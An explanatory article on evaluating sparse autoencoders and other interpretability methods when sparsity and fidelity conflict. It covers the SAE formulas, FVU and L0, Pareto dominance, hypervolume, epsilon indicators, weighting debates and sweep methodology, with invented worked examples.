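# Comparing interpretability methods when quality has several competing dimensions

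## What is being compared, and why is one score not enough?

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. A language model such as GPT-4 consists of a very large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, and engineers can design that procedure without knowing what the resulting numbers do. Interpretability methods turn part of a model's computation into something a person can read, such as a list of the concepts present at some point in a text or a diagram of the components that carry out a task. Every such explanation simplifies the model, so a short one misses some of what the model does, but one that leaves out very little is nearly as hard to read as the model itself.

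When researchers compare two methods, they usually measure how simple and how accurate each method's explanations are, then plot one against the other. Most of this work is on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary.

### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one vector of numbers per token. These vectors are the model's activations; in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, each has 4,096 entries. SAE researchers often work on the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel. Each component reads from it and adds its output back, so the vector at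 a given layer is a running total.

Individual neurons, meaning single entries of an activation vector, are a natural place to start, but they are often hard to interpret from the texts on which their values are high. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

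The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern spread across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every concept to have its own.

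### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

Each row of the matrix W belongs to one latent, which is the name for a unit of the dictionary. Multiplying the row by x gives a score, the offset b shifts the score, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. A latent is active on a token if its entry in f is above zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original activation:

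x̂ = D f + c

Each column of D is a direction with as many entries as the activation. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's strength, sums the results and adds a constant vector c. The dictionary is much larger than the activation. The SAEs that He and colleagues released for Llama-3.1-8B have about 32,000 or 128,000 latents, eight or thirty-two times the number of neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

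Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths in f multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and gradient-based training needs a nonzero slope. Penalising strengths instead makes training underestimate them, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose correct strength is 1. With λ = 1 the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½, so training settles on half the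 true strength even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. Several later designs exist mainly to avoid shrinkage. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would also lower the penalty without changing the output, so researchers fix each direction's length at one.

### Measuring sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. A lower L0 means a sparser description. The average can hide a wide spread. For example, one SAE in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

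Mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. It is hard to interpret on its own because some layers have much larger activations than others. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this by dividing the mean squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and at 1 the SAE does no better than the constant guess. Some papers report explained variance, which is 1 minus FVU.

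A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Let activations have only two entries, let their average be (0, 0), and let the dictionary hold four latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four directions as its rows, with an offset of −0.5 for each latent, and c is zero. For the activation x = (4, 1):

- The scores are 3.5, 0.5, −4.5 and −1.5, so f = (3.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Two latents are active and L0 is 2.
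- The reconstruction is (3.5, 0.5). It misses each entry by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
- Guessing the average (0, 0) would give a squared error of 16 + 1 = 17, so the FVU is 0.5 / 17, or about 0.03.

With real data, one averages the numerator and denominator of that fraction over many activations each before dividing. Some software also divides the squared error by the number of entries, which would make the error 0.25 here. The FVU stays the same as long as the numerator and denominator use the same convention.

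### Circuits and input attributions

SAEs describe what is present in an activation, while circuits describe how a model produces a behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher proposes as responsible for a behaviour, such as the much-studied one of completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The components may be whole attention heads, which move information between tokens, or SAE latents. Some researchers look for circuits behind a general capability by collecting prompts that exercise it and checking whether the circuit alone recovers the model's performance on them. The full model passes this test trivially, while a circuit of three components is easy to read but may fail it, so size and accuracy conflict here too.

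Input attributions score each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, for its influence on one particular output. One common technique computes how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. The result is a highlighted text or image. A reader can take in five highlighted words more easily than fifty, but five may be too few to account for the prediction. Barez and colleagues note that such scores do not show how the model processes the parts it relies on. Different attribution methods can also give very different scores for the same prediction, and some give scores that hardly depend on the model's parameters.

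### Fidelity, faithfulness and usefulness

So far, "accurate" has covered several properties, and a method can have one without the others. Fidelity is the narrowest of them. An SAE has high fidelity if its reconstructions closely match the original activations, which FVU measures, or if the model still predicts text well when a researcher replaces the activations with the reconstructions, which is the basis of a score called loss recovered. Both scores evaluate all the latents together and don't depend on what a researcher believes about any one of them.

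Faithfulness concerns whether an explanation correctly describes what the model's behavior depends on. Suppose someone sees that a latent is active on plural nouns and concludes that the model uses it to get verb endings right. The latent may fire exactly as described and contribute to an excellent FVU while the model's choice of verb depends on something else. Shu and colleagues report that SAEs often recover latents that track parts of speech or the depth of a phrase in a sentence, but that changing those latents frequently leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Only intervention can show whether the model uses a latent as claimed. Barez and colleagues propose testing whether removing the latent removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the concept (sufficiency), and whether the effect is confined to that concept (specificity).

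An explanation is useful if someone can do something with it, such as detecting a concept or changing a behaviour. An SAE with high fidelity and very sparse activations may still not be useful. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case, an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation. It reconstructs any activation perfectly with one active latent, so its L0 and error are the best possible, but it reveals no structure. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. For example, a latent that merely accompanies a concept can serve as a detector for it, even if the model does not use that latent.

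Researchers who build SAEs mostly acknowledge the gap between their scores and practical usefulness. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that people and a language model could interpret the latents of their new design about as well as those of its rivals, but wrote that it was unclear how such ratings relate to practical usefulness. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

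### Why a method gives a curve

"SAE" names a family of methods, and its members differ mainly in how they decide which latents are active. Six types come up repeatedly:

- ReLU SAEs keep every latent with a positive score and rely on the penalty on strengths to make most scores negative.
- Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their strengths, and apply the penalty only to the deciding step.
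- TopK SAEs keep the k highest scores on each token and need no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average, so some tokens get more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set scores below it to zero and leave scores above it unchanged; their penalty counts active latents directly, with an approximated slope for training.
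- Matryoshka SAEs, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *SynthSAEBench*, must reconstruct the activation several times over, from a small first part of the dictionary and then from larger and larger parts, which concentrates general concepts in the early latents.

Each type is a general method, and a researcher can only measure a configuration of it, meaning one network trained on a particular layer of a particular model, with a particular dictionary size, sparsity setting, amount of data and random seed. For example, Bussmann and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small with penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008, chosen so that L0 would be near 16, 32 and 64. These are three configurations of one method, and no single one represents JumpReLU SAEs as a whole. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents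 and L0 from 20 to 1,000.

The sparsity setting matters because sparsity and fidelity conflict. With a fixed dictionary, any sum of ten directions is also a sum of eleven in which the last has strength zero, so allowing more active latents can't raise the best achievable error. With no active latents, an SAE can only guess the average, which gives an FVU of 1. With about as many active latents as neurons, reconstruction becomes trivial, so the useful comparisons are between these two extremes.

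The made-up activation (4, 1) shows both the conflict and the difference a method can make. The table adds a second ReLU setting, with an offset of −1.5, and two TopK settings without offsets.

| Configuration | Strengths f | L0 | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, offset −0.5 | (3.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| ReLU, offset −1.5 | (2.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3.25 | 0.19 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
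| TopK, k = 1 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

Within each method, using one latent instead of two raises the error. The training loss is 0.5 + 4λ for the denser ReLU setting and 3.25 + 2.5λ for the sparser one, so the denser setting has the lower loss only when λ is below about 1.8. Changing λ, or k in a TopK SAE, thus moves a method along its own curve. At an L0 of 1, the TopK error is less than a third of the ReLU error, because the ReLU offset that sets the weak latent to zero also shrinks the strong one. A JumpReLU threshold of 2 would give the same result as k = 1. Quoting the FVU alone would put the ReLU setting with two latents (0.03) ahead of the TopK setting with one (0.06), but the comparison would mostly reflect that the ReLU setting uses twice as many latents.

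Comparing all methods at a single L0 would require a reason for choosing that value, and the available evidence does not supply a general one. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, lower L0 often helped human interpretability, higher L0 improved reconstruction, and some tasks went best at intermediate values. They also decided against combining their eight metrics into a single score. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and the weights would be arbitrary, since a user who wants latents that are easy to read would choose different weights from one who needs accurate reconstructions.

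## When does one method's set of results beat another's?

If two SAEs reconstruct activations from the same layer and one has both a lower L0 and a lower FVU, it is better by these two measures, whatever balance of sparsity and accuracy a user wants. Comparing methods is harder because each produces several SAEs, and each method usually beats the other in some comparisons. The tools for such cases come from multi-objective optimisation, which studies choices with conflicting goals.

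### Dominance and the frontier

*Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions for problems in which lower values are better on every axis. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and strictly better on at least one. An SAE with an L0 of 40 and an FVU of 0.20, written (40, 0.20), dominates SAEs at (50, 0.20) and (60, 0.25). An SAE at (30, 0.22) is sparser but less accurate than the one at (40, 0.20), so neither dominates the other and the two are incomparable. The frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates.

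Weights give another way to describe dominance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark as a list of scores together with a set of permitted weightings. A benchmark with a single permitted weighting is an ordinary leaderboard. If every possible weighting is permitted, one result does at least as well as another under all of them exactly when it is at least as good on every axis. So a user who accepts the axes can discard a dominated result without deciding how to weight them.

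The definition extends from results to sets. Set A dominates set B if every result in B has a counterpart in A that is at least as good on every axis, and the same does not hold with A and B swapped. Take two invented methods with three trained SAEs each, again as pairs of L0 and FVU:

| Method | Sparsest SAE | Middle SAE | Densest SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0.30) | (40, 0.20) | (100, 0.16) |
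| B | (30, 0.22) | (80, 0.17) | (150, 0.10) |

In order of rising L0, the six SAEs alternate between A and B, and the FVU falls at every step. No SAE dominates any other, all six are on the joint frontier, and neither set dominates. (The example treats the values as exact, although retraining an SAE would change them a little.)

Incomparable sets are common because one uncovered result is enough to prevent dominance. B has no SAE with an L0 of 10 or less, so it could not dominate A even if its other SAEs were far better. B's developers may simply never have trained an SAE that sparse. Real methods can also differ in one range of L0 and hardly at all in another. Karvonen and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs were clearly best at reconstruction and ReLU SAEs worst at an L0 below 100, but that most types performed about equally well between 100 and 500.

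Adding axes makes dominance rarer. A dominated result can join the frontier by doing well on the new axis, and an undominated result stays there unless another result that tied with it exactly on all the old axes beats it on the new one. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations worse than BatchTopK SAEs in the same tests but showed less absorption, where a latent for a general concept fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. Anyone who measures absorption as well as reconstruction therefore has a reason to keep both types.

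Dominance becomes rarer as axes are added. If 200 results have independent random scores on every axis, on average about 6 of them are undominated with two axes, 18 with three and 150 with eight. SAEBench has about 200 results and eight metrics. Those metrics are not independent, so 150 is not a forecast, but a table with that many columns will rarely produce a winner by dominance alone. Karl and colleagues describe the same difficulty in NSGA-II, a popular search algorithm that ranks candidates by dominance. It works very well for two goals but breaks down for many, because dominance then separates few of the candidates.

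### Hypervolume

One way to get a complete ranking is to give each set a number. The most popular choice is the hypervolume, which early papers called the "size of the space covered" (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020, *The Hypervolume Indicator*). It requires a reference point, which with two axes is a pair of values marking the worst outcome of interest. Each result covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, which contains the outcomes no better than the result and no worse than the reference point. The hypervolume is the area that a set's rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. With three axes it is a volume, and the time needed to compute it rises steeply as axes are added.

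With the reference point at (200, 0.40), each area divides into vertical strips, one starting at each SAE's L0. The height of a strip is 0.40 minus the lowest FVU among the method's SAEs at that L0 or lower.

- Method A: 30 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.24 = 39.
- Method B: 50 × 0.18 + 70 × 0.23 + 50 × 0.30 = 40.1.

B wins narrowly. If the reference point moves to (120, 0.40), A's last strip shrinks from 100 to 20 units wide and A's total falls to 19.8. B's most accurate SAE has an L0 of 150 and now lies outside the region, so B's total falls further, to 50 × 0.18 + 40 × 0.23 = 18.2, and A wins.

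B's area overtakes A's when the reference L0 is about 182. Each unit increase in the reference L0 beyond 150 adds 0.30 to B's area and only 0.24 to A's, even though neither method has an SAE in that range. A high reference L0 therefore favours whichever method has the most accurate dense SAE.

Several conventions exist for placing the reference point, but they don't settle the example convincingly. Karl and colleagues report that researchers often use the worst value on each axis among the frontier results, or a point slightly beyond it. Here the worst values give (150, 0.30), where B wins by 13.1 to 13.0. At that setting A's sparsest SAE and B's densest SAE contribute nothing, because their rectangles have no area. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that avoids this. The rule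 rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and, for sets of μ results, puts the reference point at 1 + 1/(μ − 1) on each. On a straight frontier with evenly spaced results, every result then contributes the same area. For three results the rule gives 1.5, or (220, 0.40) in the original units, and B wins by 46.1 to 43.8. But the rule assumes a straight frontier, and sparsity-fidelity frontiers are usually curved.

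Only some changes of scale affect the comparison. Karl and colleagues recommend rescaling all axes to the range from 0 to 1, since differences in magnitude may bias indicators such as the hypervolume. Guerreiro and colleagues state that rescaling doesn't change how the hypervolume ranks sets. They are right if the reference point is rescaled along with the axes. For example, writing FVU in percent multiplies both areas by 100, so their ranking stays the same. Rescaling can still affect the result indirectly if a researcher chooses a new reference point afterwards.

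Putting L0 on a log2 scale does change the ranking. With the reference point at (200, 0.40), A wins by 0.704 to 0.588, whereas B won on the ordinary scale. The range from 10 to 40, where A has the sparsest SAE, is now as wide as the range from 50 to 200, because each spans two doublings. A log scale is reasonable for someone who thinks that going from 10 active latents to 20 makes an explanation as much harder to read as going from 100 to 200. The ordinary scale suits someone who needs the same amount of attention for each additional latent.

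*Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation* (Decancq and Lugo, 2008) shows how much such a choice can matter in the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. The index used the logarithm of income, so an extra year of life expectancy counted as much as nearly $7,000 of income per head in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire.

Despite this sensitivity, the hypervolume agrees with dominance, unlike most simple summaries. If A dominates B, A has the larger hypervolume for every reference point that is worse than all the results on both axes. The average FVU of a method's SAEs can disagree with dominance. A's average would improve from 0.22 to 0.18 if A's developers deleted their sparsest SAE, even though the smaller set offers a user nothing new. Guerreiro and colleagues report that only indicators based on hypervolume are known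 to agree with dominance in this strict sense.

A set with a larger hypervolume does not necessarily dominate the other. The larger hypervolume shows only that the other set does not dominate it. In the example, neither set dominates, so which one has the larger hypervolume depends on the reference point and the scale. A researcher who reports a hypervolume should therefore also report the reference point and scale, and preferably check whether the same set comes out ahead under other reasonable choices. The same caution applies to related summaries, such as the area under a circuit's faithfulness curve.

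### The multiplicative epsilon indicator

A different summary needs no reference point. The multiplicative epsilon indicator measures how much slack one set needs before it covers the other. To compare a result a with a result b, divide a's L0 by b's L0 and a's FVU by b's FVU, and keep the larger ratio. For each b in B, choose the a in A with the smallest such ratio. The indicator is the largest value that remains:

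ε(A, B) = max over b in B of min over a in A of max( L0(a)/L0(b), FVU(a)/FVU(b) )

If ε(A, B) is 1 or less, A covers everything in B. If it is 1.6, A would cover B once we relaxed the requirement to match B by a factor of 1.6 on both axes.

| SAE to cover | Best match in the other set | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|
| B (30, 0.22) | A (40, 0.20) | 1.33 |
| B (80, 0.17) | A (40, 0.20) | 1.18 |
| B (150, 0.10) | A (100, 0.16) | 1.60 |
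| A (10, 0.30) | B (30, 0.22) | 3.00 |
| A (40, 0.20) | B (30, 0.22) | 1.10 |
| A (100, 0.16) | B (80, 0.17) | 1.06 |

A needs a factor of 1.6 to cover B, and B needs a factor of 3 to cover A, so A scores better. Because the indicator takes the worst case, B's factor of 3 comes from a single SAE, A's at an L0 of 10. Without that SAE, B would need a factor of only 1.1 and would score better than A. The factors also depend on whether the axis shows FVU or explained variance. An FVU of 0.16 is 1.6 times an FVU of 0.10, but the corresponding explained variances, 0.84 and 0.90, differ by only 7%. Using explained variance lowers A's factor from 1.6 to 1.11 and leaves B's at 3.

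The slack for each SAE is often more informative than the final number. In the table, B nearly matches A except at very low L0, and a user who never needs such sparse descriptions can ignore that gap.

### How a user's preferences enter

Someone who has to choose one SAE needs a rule for trading FVU against L0. Emmerich and Deutz (2025) note in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* that people have traditionally handled several goals by reducing them to one, which is called scalarization. The simplest version is a weighted sum, FVU + w × L0, where w is the increase in FVU that the user would accept to have one fewer active latent. The user picks the SAE with the lowest sum.

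A threshold works differently: the user sets a minimum standard on one axis and takes the best result on the other among those that meet it. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) suggests this for anonymised data, where an organisation can fix the highest risk of disclosure it tolerates and then release the most useful version within that limit. For SAEs, the standard might be a maximum FVU. A fixed budget is the same rule with the limit on cost, for example a maximum number of active latents that a person can read. Applied to the six invented SAEs, these rules give:

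| Rule | Chosen SAE | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest FVU + 0.005 × L0 | (10, 0.30) | A |
| Lowest FVU + 0.003 × L0 | (30, 0.22) | B |
| Lowest FVU + 0.0015 × L0 | (40, 0.20) | A |
| Lowest FVU + 0.0005 × L0 | (150, 0.10) | B |
| Lowest L0 with FVU at most 0.17 | (80, 0.17) | B |
| Lowest FVU with L0 at most 100 | (100, 0.16) | A |

Each of the six SAEs is the right choice for some users. But no value of w selects (80, 0.17) or (100, 0.16), even though both are on the frontier. Both lie above the straight line from (40, 0.20) to (150, 0.10), so for any w, at least one end of the line has a lower weighted sum. Karl and colleagues describe this as a general limit of weighted sums, which cannot select points where the frontier bulges towards worse values. Thresholds and budgets can select such points, and so can a rule that minimises the larger of the weighted distances from the best value on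 each axis.

This also limits what one can infer from a choice. *pymoo* (2020), a software library for multi-objective problems, can assign each frontier result "pseudo-weights" based on its distance from the worst value on each axis. The SAE at (100, 0.16) gets pseudo-weights of about 0.34 for sparsity and 0.66 for fidelity, but no weighted sum would select it with these or any other weights.

Whether a limit or a weight is more suitable depends on the use. Karl and colleagues give the example of memory, where a device may have a hard cap or its owner may just want to use as little as possible. They warn that both limits and weights are hard to set before one knows what is achievable. Estimating the frontier first helps. In the FVU example, a user can then see that raising the limit from 80 active latents to 100 lowers the best FVU only from 0.17 to 0.16, while raising it to 150 lowers it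 to 0.10.

Some leaderboards estimate the rate of exchange from the models themselves. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) sorts language models by accuracy, computes how much memory or speed changes per point of accuracy between neighbouring models, and averages the results. It then uses that average to convert every metric into points of accuracy before weighting them. The same calculation on the six SAEs makes 0.01 of FVU worth about ten active latents, and at that rate A's SAE at (40, 0.20) is best. The rate depends on which models developers have built, so it changes whenever someone adds a model, and a user may well value latents differently. Ma and colleagues offer the rate only as a starting point and let users change the weights.

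### The dispute over a single score

SAEBench gives no overall score because Karvonen and colleagues consider any weighting of its metrics arbitrary. Someone would have to choose how much reconstruction counts relative to disentanglement, and that choice can't be derived from the measurements. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote in their announcement of the benchmark that the best SAE depends on the downstream task, so a single number would obscure the trade-offs. For example, a Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE could have equal totals, one because it is better at reconstruction and the other because it is better at disentanglement. A user who needs accurate reconstruction couldn't tell from the totals which one to use.

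Weights can't always be replaced by a vote based on how each metric ranks the candidates. With two axes, each axis favours a different member of any incomparable pair, so the vote is tied. With more axes, the results can form a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark of language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, counting accuracy, response time and output length as one vote each. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. When the paper searched over sets of three metrics, it found such cycles in 51 of the subjects.

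Averaging each model's ranks prevents cycles, but it makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. In high school world history, adding a Llama-2 model that was less accurate than all fifteen models already included moved GPT-3.5 from behind Claude-3-Opus to ahead of it. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects. They also identify conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking. One condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric has a single best position and ranks models lower the further they are from it. This held for all subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested, so benchmark designers would have to check for it before relying on votes.

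The main reply to Karvonen and colleagues is that when the total is left out, each reader still has to weigh the qualities. Fleurbaey (2026) makes this argument in *On dashboards and indicators* about alternatives to GDP as a measure of social progress. If a decision-maker makes consistent decisions using a table of indicators, those decisions imply a ranking of the possible outcomes, which a single number can represent. It would be better to state that number openly so that others can criticise it. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that leaderboards that rank only by accuracy in effect give every other quality a weight of zero.

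SAEBench includes some weighting choices of its own. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise, although SAEs scored best on two of their disentanglement metrics at an L0 above 400. The recommendation therefore gives those two metrics less influence than the ones that favour sparser SAEs. One of the two, RAVEL, tests whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Its score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving the other facts unchanged, which is also a choice to weight the two equally.

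The reply is sound for people who choose repeatedly and consistently, but it doesn't show that their rankings come from a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) tested this on reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where reviewers score each paper on several criteria and give it an overall rating. A model that treated the overall rating as a weighted sum of the criterion scores predicted unseen ratings worst of all the versions tried, and the most flexible version predicted them best. How much a better score on one criterion raised the rating depended substantially on the other scores, so no fixed set of weights describes how these reviewers weigh the criteria.

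We also learn little about someone's preferences from a single choice. If they use a weighted sum and pick A's SAE at (40, 0.20), we know only that their w is between about 0.0009 and 0.002.

Surveying users can give weights a better basis than a designer's guess. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that build web applications, derives its weights from users' rankings of the qualities they cared about. This makes the weights less arbitrary for the average respondent, but not for a user with unusual needs. The scores must still be put on a common scale, and *WebCoderBench* uses z-scores, which express each result as a number of standard deviations from the mean. Ma and colleagues found that z-scores can give absurd rankings when one model has an extreme value. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a program that always gave the most common answer ranked above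 BERT and T5, two far more accurate language models. The program was fast, used little memory, and had perfect scores for fairness and robustness because its answers never changed when the input did.

Equal weights carry a similar risk, so Ma and colleagues give accuracy half the total weight by default. An SAE with no active latents, at (0, 1), is also on the frontier, and it has a higher weighted sum than all six invented SAEs once w exceeds 0.07.

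Fleurbaey agrees with Karvonen and colleagues on the main point, that no single set of weights suits all users. He proposes publishing several totals, each based on an explicit view of what matters and shown with its components. For SAEs, that could mean publishing one score for people who read latents and another for people who edit a model's behaviour, alongside the full table of metrics.

Users can also often manage with rough weights. Among the six SAEs, A's (40, 0.20) is the best choice for any w between 0.001 and 0.002. On Dynaboard's sentiment task, shifting weight from accuracy to speed and memory raised FastText, a small and fast model, from last place to third, while the two most accurate models kept the top two places. Someone choosing between those two would not have needed precise weights.

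## How is a sparsity–fidelity frontier estimated from a few trained models?

Researchers never see a method's whole frontier, because each point on it is a separate SAE and training one takes a lot of computing power. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Most curves in the literature are therefore based on a handful of SAEs per method, and researchers fill in the rest by joining the points or fitting a formula to them.

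### The sweep

In their 2024 comparison of JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues followed what is now the usual procedure:

1. Fix everything except the method and its sparsity setting. They used activations from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents and 8 billion tokens of training text.
2. Train each method at several sparsity settings, which means several values of k for TopK and of the penalty λ for the other two. They mostly used five or six.
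3. Check that training has finished. They inspected the training curves and found that every SAE had converged.
4. Measure the L0 that each SAE actually has, and its fidelity, on one sample of text, preferably text that played no part in training. Their sample was 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, without special tokens such as padding.
5. Plot L0 against fidelity and join each method's points.

At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues then plotted the same kind of curve for JumpReLU SAEs across the layers of Gemma 2. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

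The fourth step matters because two curves are comparable only if they were measured on the same text. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a sequence and rises quickly after that. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, so their SAEs would probably have higher average error on passages of 1,024. Results also depend on the kind of text. The Gemma SAEs disturbed the model's predictions least on mathematics exercises and most on multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

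### Setting L0 directly or through a penalty

With a TopK SAE, the researcher chooses k, but measuring L0 is still worthwhile. Some implementations also discard negative scores, so a token with fewer than k positive scores may have fewer than k active latents. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) found in *AdaptiveK* that TopK SAEs with k set to 640 often had fewer active latents than that.

With a penalty, the researcher controls L0 only indirectly, by picking λ, training the SAE and trying again if the resulting L0 is far from the intended value. A λ that works in one layer can fail in another, because activations differ in size by orders of magnitude. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations before training so that the same values of λ would carry over between layers more reliably.

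A penalised sweep can also miss part of the frontier altogether. A training loss of the form FVU + λ × L0 is a weighted sum, so it can't select points where the frontier bends inward. Suppose that one method could produce three SAEs, P at (20, 0.30), Q at (60, 0.25) and R at (100, 0.10), with Q in such a bend. Their losses are:

| λ | P | Q | R | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.20 | R |
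| 0.0025 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | P and R |
| 0.004 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 | P |

Plotting the loss against λ shows why training never selects Q. Each SAE is a straight line that starts at its FVU and has a slope equal to its L0. R's line starts lowest and is the steepest, while P's starts highest and is the flattest. They cross at λ = 0.0025, and Q's line passes above the crossing. Training selects the SAE with the lowest loss, which is R below λ = 0.0025 and P above it, so the sweep jumps from an L0 of 100 to an L0 of 20.

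*Relax and Follow* (Essafri, Calatroni and Soubies, 2026) uses this picture for sparse regression, which predicts measurements from as few variables as possible. It distinguishes algorithms that try a preset grid of penalties from those that compute the penalties at which the best solution changes. SAE researchers use grids, so a gap in their curves can come from widely spaced penalties, in which case a finer grid will fill it, or from solutions like Q, which no value of λ will produce.

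The argument applies only roughly to SAEs. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which gradient-based training does not guarantee. It fits JumpReLU SAEs best, because their penalty counts active latents. The penalty in ReLU SAEs instead adds up how strongly the latents activate, so a sweep of ReLU SAEs may skip different points.

A simple way to aim for a point like Q is to use the penalty λ(L0/target − 1)², which grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target in either direction. With a target of 60 and λ = 1, the losses of P, Q and R are 0.74, 0.25 and 0.54, so Q has the lowest loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained JumpReLU SAEs with this penalty. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs ended up close to their targets and had about the same fidelity as SAEs trained with the ordinary penalty, which is some evidence that the ordinary sweep had not missed much there.

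Researchers can also change an SAE's sparsity after training. Gao and colleagues took finished ReLU SAEs and kept only the k highest scores on each token. Sometimes a weak penalty followed by this cut gave a better result than a stronger penalty that led to the same L0. A curve for ReLU SAEs therefore depends on whether researchers allow this step. When Gao and colleagues raised k in a finished TopK SAE, the error fell slightly at first and then became much worse, so one TopK SAE can't replace a sweep of separately trained ones.

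### Joining the points

Penalised methods rarely land on the same L0 as each other, so comparing them at a fixed L0 usually requires interpolation. Suppose someone has ReLU SAEs at (100, 0.20) and (200, 0.15) and wants to compare them with a TopK SAE at an L0 of 128. There are at least three ways to fill in the missing value:

- Use the best existing SAE with an L0 of 128 or less, which gives an FVU of 0.200.
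- Draw a straight line between the two points, which gives 0.186.
- Draw a straight line after taking logarithms of both L0 and FVU, which gives 0.181.

The first rule gives a result that a user could get today, while the other two estimate what a new SAE would achieve. The logarithmic version is exact if FVU is proportional to a power of L0. Gao and colleagues used the logarithmic version to compare TopK with other methods at an L0 of 128. In this example, the choice of rule changes the FVU by almost 0.02, so a TopK SAE with an FVU of 0.19 would win by the first rule and lose by the other two.

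Interpolation also needs points on both sides of the target L0. When Gao and colleagues swept the penalty for one version of ProLU, a design similar to JumpReLU, every SAE had an L0 below 25, even with very weak penalties. Extending this version's curve to an L0 of 128 would be a guess about L0 values the method may not be able to reach.
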